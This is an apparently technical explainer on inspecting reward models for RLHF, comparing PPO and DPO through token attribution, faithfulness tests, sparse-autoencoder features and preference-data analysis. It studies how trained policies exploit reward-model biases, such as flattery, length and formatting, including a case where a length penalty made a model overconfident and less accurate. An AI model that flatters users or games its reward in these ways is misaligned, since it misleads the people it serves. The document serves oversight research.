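Detailed labels leave a record that people can read later. A scalar reward leaves only a number, so anyone who oversees the training has to reconstruct the rest. An overseer might ask three different things about the bridge summary's score of 1.2:

- Reasons: why did the summary get this score?
- Parts: which words raised the score, and which lowered it?
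- Effects: what will training on such scores make the model do?

Researchers call a reward "interpretable" in all three senses, but answering one question doesn't answer the others. An overseer may find that the "40" lowered the score without learning whether the reward model penalises false figures or just large ones. Even if it penalises false figures, training might teach the policy either to get its figures right or to leave them out.

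PPO and DPO provide different objects to examine.

| Object | Reasons | Parts | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | Only with further methods | Edit the text and score it again | A preview, by picking the highest-scoring of many responses |
| PPO's critic | None | Where the expected score rose or fell | The average score to expect from the current policy |
| DPO's implicit reward | Only with further methods | A score for every token | Which texts training made more probable, once it has finished |

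The critic helps an overseer least. An accurate critic would show the expected score falling at the "40", but critics are often inaccurate, and their estimates change with the policy.

### Is PPO easier to inspect than DPO?

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that DPO gives up the "explicit, inspectable" reward model that PPO uses. Developers have this model before PPO changes the policy, so they can test it on new pairs, look for jailbreaks that it scores too highly, and retrain it if the results are bad. What they learn about it usually remains true throughout training, whereas DPO's reward changes with every update.

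DPO trains no separate reward model, but anyone with the trained model and the reference model can compute the implicit reward of any text. This reward is a sum of per-token terms, which developers can examine before they release the model. RED also gets a per-token breakdown, but from an explicit reward model.

Both sides' arguments are weaker than they seem. A separate reward model has billions of parameters, so it may still be opaque, and an accuracy of 75% on test pairs shows how often it agrees with the labellers but not why. DPO's token scores measure exactly how much training changed each token's probability, but the largest changes may not fall on the tokens the labellers objected to. They did in the job-offer demonstration, where the planted errors stood out.

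Developers who use DPO could train an explicit reward model on the same pairs and study that. But its reward can diverge from DPO's implicit reward when the wording of a response changes, so findings about one may not hold for the other.

### Testing whether a token map is faithful

A token map is faithful if it matches how the scoring model arrives at its score, and plausible if it looks sensible to a person. The people who judged RED's examples reasonable were rating plausibility.

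The basic test of faithfulness is to replace one token, keep the rest of the response, and score it again. The token's effect is the original score minus the new one.

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces each token with the padding token, which carries almost no meaning. Suppose replacing "40" this way raises the bridge summary's score from 1.2 to 1.9, so the effect of "40" is −0.7. If the overseer writes "4" instead and the score rises to 2.8, the effect is −1.6. If "forty" leaves the score at 1.2, the effect is 0, which suggests that the score depends on the amount and not on the particular token. All three results are correct, but each measures the effect of "40" relative to a different replacement.

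A related test checks the whole map. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes deleting tokens from most to least important, which should make the score drop quickly if the map is faithful. Deleting words also shifts the position of every later word and can change how the text splits into tokens, so *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the words in place and prevents the network from attending to them. Both papers explain the outputs of language models, but the tests also work for reward scores. As with SCAR's blanks, the score may drop because of the gap itself, a problem that a natural substitute such as "4" avoids.

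DPO's token scores can fail the replacement test even when training has worked perfectly. In the two-choice example, the optimal scores are 0.26 for A and 0.38 for C, a total of 0.64. Replacing A with B gives BC, with scores of −0.36 and 0. The total falls by 1.00, but the scores of A and B differ by only 0.62. The other 0.38 comes from C, whose score falls to 0 even though the token did not change. The scores are correct advantages under the optimal policy, but they don't measure what each token contributes to the finished response.

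Because the labels fit many different token rewards, even a faithful map describes the model, not the labellers' reasons. The same ambiguity can affect maps of explicit reward models. RED, for example, relies on scores for unfinished text, which comparisons of complete responses do not determine. Two reward models could therefore give every complete response the same score but give the "40" opposite credits under RED. Replacing "40" with "4" would change both models' scores by the same amount, because the original and edited responses are both complete.

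Replacing each token of the bridge summary, one at a time, takes 120 extra runs of the reward model. Wu, Tan and colleagues approximate the effects of all these replacements from the gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, but replacing a token is a large change, so an overseer should check the important tokens by actually replacing them.

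Success in training is weak evidence that a map is faithful. The same team used its map to divide a reward model's rating of each step in a mathematical solution among the step's tokens. Together with GRPO, this raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on seven benchmarks from 48.0% to 53.8%, although some of the gain may come from the step ratings, which GRPO alone did not receive. The method uses only the size of each token's effect, not its direction, so a token that lowered the score of a good step can still earn extra reward. An overseer needs to know whether a token helped or hurt, but a version of the method that kept the direction trained worse.

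### Searching for the best and worst answers

Overseers can also look for the texts that a reward model scores highest and lowest. Christian and colleagues had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

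Two models from the same developer scored words very differently. One gave its highest score to "LOVE" and its lowest to slurs and words for violent crimes. The other gave its highest score to "freedom" and its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that these words appeared disproportionately often in rejected responses.

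The team took its human baseline from a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million comparisons of things, people and concepts. Two reward models ordered a random pair of these items the same way about 78% of the time on average, ignoring ties. A reward model and the human ranking agreed about 65% of the time. "Universe" was first in the human ranking but had an average rank of 320 among the models. The site's users were volunteers who also saw pictures, so some disagreement is unsurprising.

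The search also found preferences that have little to do with values. Most of the models gave higher scores to more common words. In a search over short strings of tokens, the model that had given "LOVE" 4.6 gave the same word between asterisks 9.0, apparently because of the formatting.

These results describe the reward model's extremes, which a policy may never reach because ordinary responses are much longer than one word and the KL penalty discourages strange strings. The team also ranked tokens by a fine-tuned language model's probabilities, but common words such as "The" and "A" dominated the list. DPO's implicit reward would partly correct for this, because it divides the trained model's probability by the reference model's. Running each of these two models once would give the implicit reward of every possible first token, so overseers could use a version of the search with DPO too.

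### Breaking the score into features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's internal state as a combination of a few active features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. The method suits explicit reward models because, as Razin and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final internal state: r = u · h, where h is that state and u holds the weights. If the autoencoder rewrites h as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where f is a feature's strength and d its direction, then

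r ≈ f₁(u · d₁) + f₂(u · d₂) + …

Each feature adds or subtracts a definite number of points. The bridge summary's 1.2 might be +1.5 for clear structure, +0.6 for specific detail and −0.9 for contradicting the source. DPO's reward does not split this way because it adds up log probabilities from every position. For language models after RLHF, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* trains probes to estimate the feedback from the model's internal activity and compares the estimates with the true feedback.

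*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find the features that most affect the score of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. *SparseRM* (2025) looked for features that separate true answers from false ones in Gemma 2. Of the ten most prominent, four concerned the correctness of statements, including one described as "WRONG, untrue remarks", and another concerned jokes and pranks. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) found one feature for ethical considerations and another for structured, analytical content.

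In that last study, GPT-4o described each feature after reading texts that activated it. Such a description can be plausible without being faithful. *BiasReducer* (2026) warns that a sparse decomposition alone does not determine which feature stands for which quality. It trains selected features to follow length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence, and uses lengthened and shortened versions of responses to work out which direction corresponds to greater length. *SteerRM* (2026) also starts from paired responses, which differ in format or style, then suppresses the features that respond to format. Rescoring a response with a feature suppressed applies the replacement test to a feature instead of a token.

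Developers can also build the breakdown into the reward model. ArmoRM, one of the ten models in the token search, scores several qualities separately and combines them with learned weights. This shows an overseer which quality raised or lowered the total. But each quality's score comes from a large network, and a "helpfulness" score may reward length. ArmoRM also ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* above every other item on the comparison website, so scoring qualities separately doesn't guarantee sensible judgements.

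### Describing what the labels reward

A description of the preference pairs themselves is equally useful for PPO and DPO. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, produce one in three steps:

1. They represent each response as a list of numbers, subtract one response's list from the other's, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It has 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair.
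2. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the difference in words. The team keeps a description only if it predicts the feature's values on other pairs.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

The features recovered about 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's advantage over guessing, so a short list in plain language explained much, but not all, of what the labels reward. Some labellers in one dataset had written down their reasons, which matched at least one active feature in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

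The descriptions exposed conflicts between datasets. On LMArena, a website where users vote on chatbot responses, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which compares datasets on a list of named traits, found that general votes from a site of this kind did not favour polite responses, although other datasets did.

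Movva and colleagues then tested whether the refusal feature mattered. They reversed the labels of up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which it was strongest and trained reward models on the original and altered data. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% with the original data to 46.2% with the altered data (chance is 25%), with no significant loss on other tests. This is better evidence than the regression alone, which shows only that a feature and a preference are correlated.

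A description can still mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered the predicted win rate by 34 points. The examples suggest that responses mentioned it where it was irrelevant, and the labellers were not especially hostile to the subject itself. A reward model might still learn to penalise it everywhere.

### A preference for flattery behind a single score

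Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a flatmate in which the user was clearly at fault, and asks for an opinion. A frank response of 250 words scores 1.9, and a response of 120 words that takes the user's side scores 2.0. The reward model seems almost indifferent. The overseer then rewrites each response at the other length, keeping its opinion the same, and scores all four:

| Response | 120 words | 250 words |
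|---|---|---|
| Frank | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Flattering | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Flattery adds 0.6 and length adds 0.5. In the original pair, the two preferences nearly cancelled out.

These scores are invented, but flattery and brevity do tend to occur together. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examined 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt.

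Paired rewrites are the most direct way to reveal the preferences for length and flattery, because they change one quality while holding the other constant. Token maps would miss the preference for length because replacing a word with padding leaves the length unchanged. One-word searches would miss it too, since all the answers are equally short. Separate quality scores would reveal the preference for flattery only if someone had included flattery among the qualities to score.

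An overseer must already suspect flattery to test for it with rewrites, and a description of the preference data could raise that suspicion. This works only if the data includes conversations in which users express opinions that a response can endorse or correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that LMArena's data had more invalid user claims than Anthropic's and a much larger share of users who were not open to correction. A dataset without such conversations would reveal little about flattery, but a reward model trained on it could still prefer flattery.

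The rewriting test also works for DPO. The overseer should use several versions of each response, because an implicit reward can change with the wording alone.

### From the reward to the trained model

Suppose the developers discover only the preference for length and remove it. The frank response's score falls from 1.9 to 1.4, while the flattering one still scores 2.0. The correction works as intended, but it also makes the optimal policy far more sycophantic. If the reference model writes the two responses equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy favours flattery by e^(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7 to 1, before the correction and by e^(0.6/0.1), or about 400 to 1, after it.

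Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They produced an example with a different bias by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracting up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens.

| Measure | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

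Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a multiple-choice test would have missed the damage. Sycophancy did not change significantly either. The team suggests that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models then score the unhedged answers as confident.

The paper also proves that examining a reward model on a fixed set of responses, however large, cannot rule out such a shift. The proof constructs four cases that have the same reward model, correction, test responses and true quality for each response, but different reference models. Training improves the policy cleanly in one case, improves it with a side effect in another, shifts it to a different bias in a third, and makes it worse in the fourth. The outcomes can differ because training depends on the responses that the policy writes, and the fixed set may contain few of them.

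Testing PPO's separate reward model before training can reveal faults, but it can't show which of them the policy will exploit, and this limits the main argument for having a separate model. Developers have to look at the responses that the reward selects. They can preview these by having the reference model write many responses to each prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one, or by running a short period of training. They should then measure the responses' quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference learning and found none that reported all the evidence needed.

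The same requirement applies to DPO, where developers can sample from the trained policy. DPO's implicit reward cannot replace these samples, because the policy may almost never write the texts that score highest. With either method, developers would not notice a shift towards a quality they do not measure.
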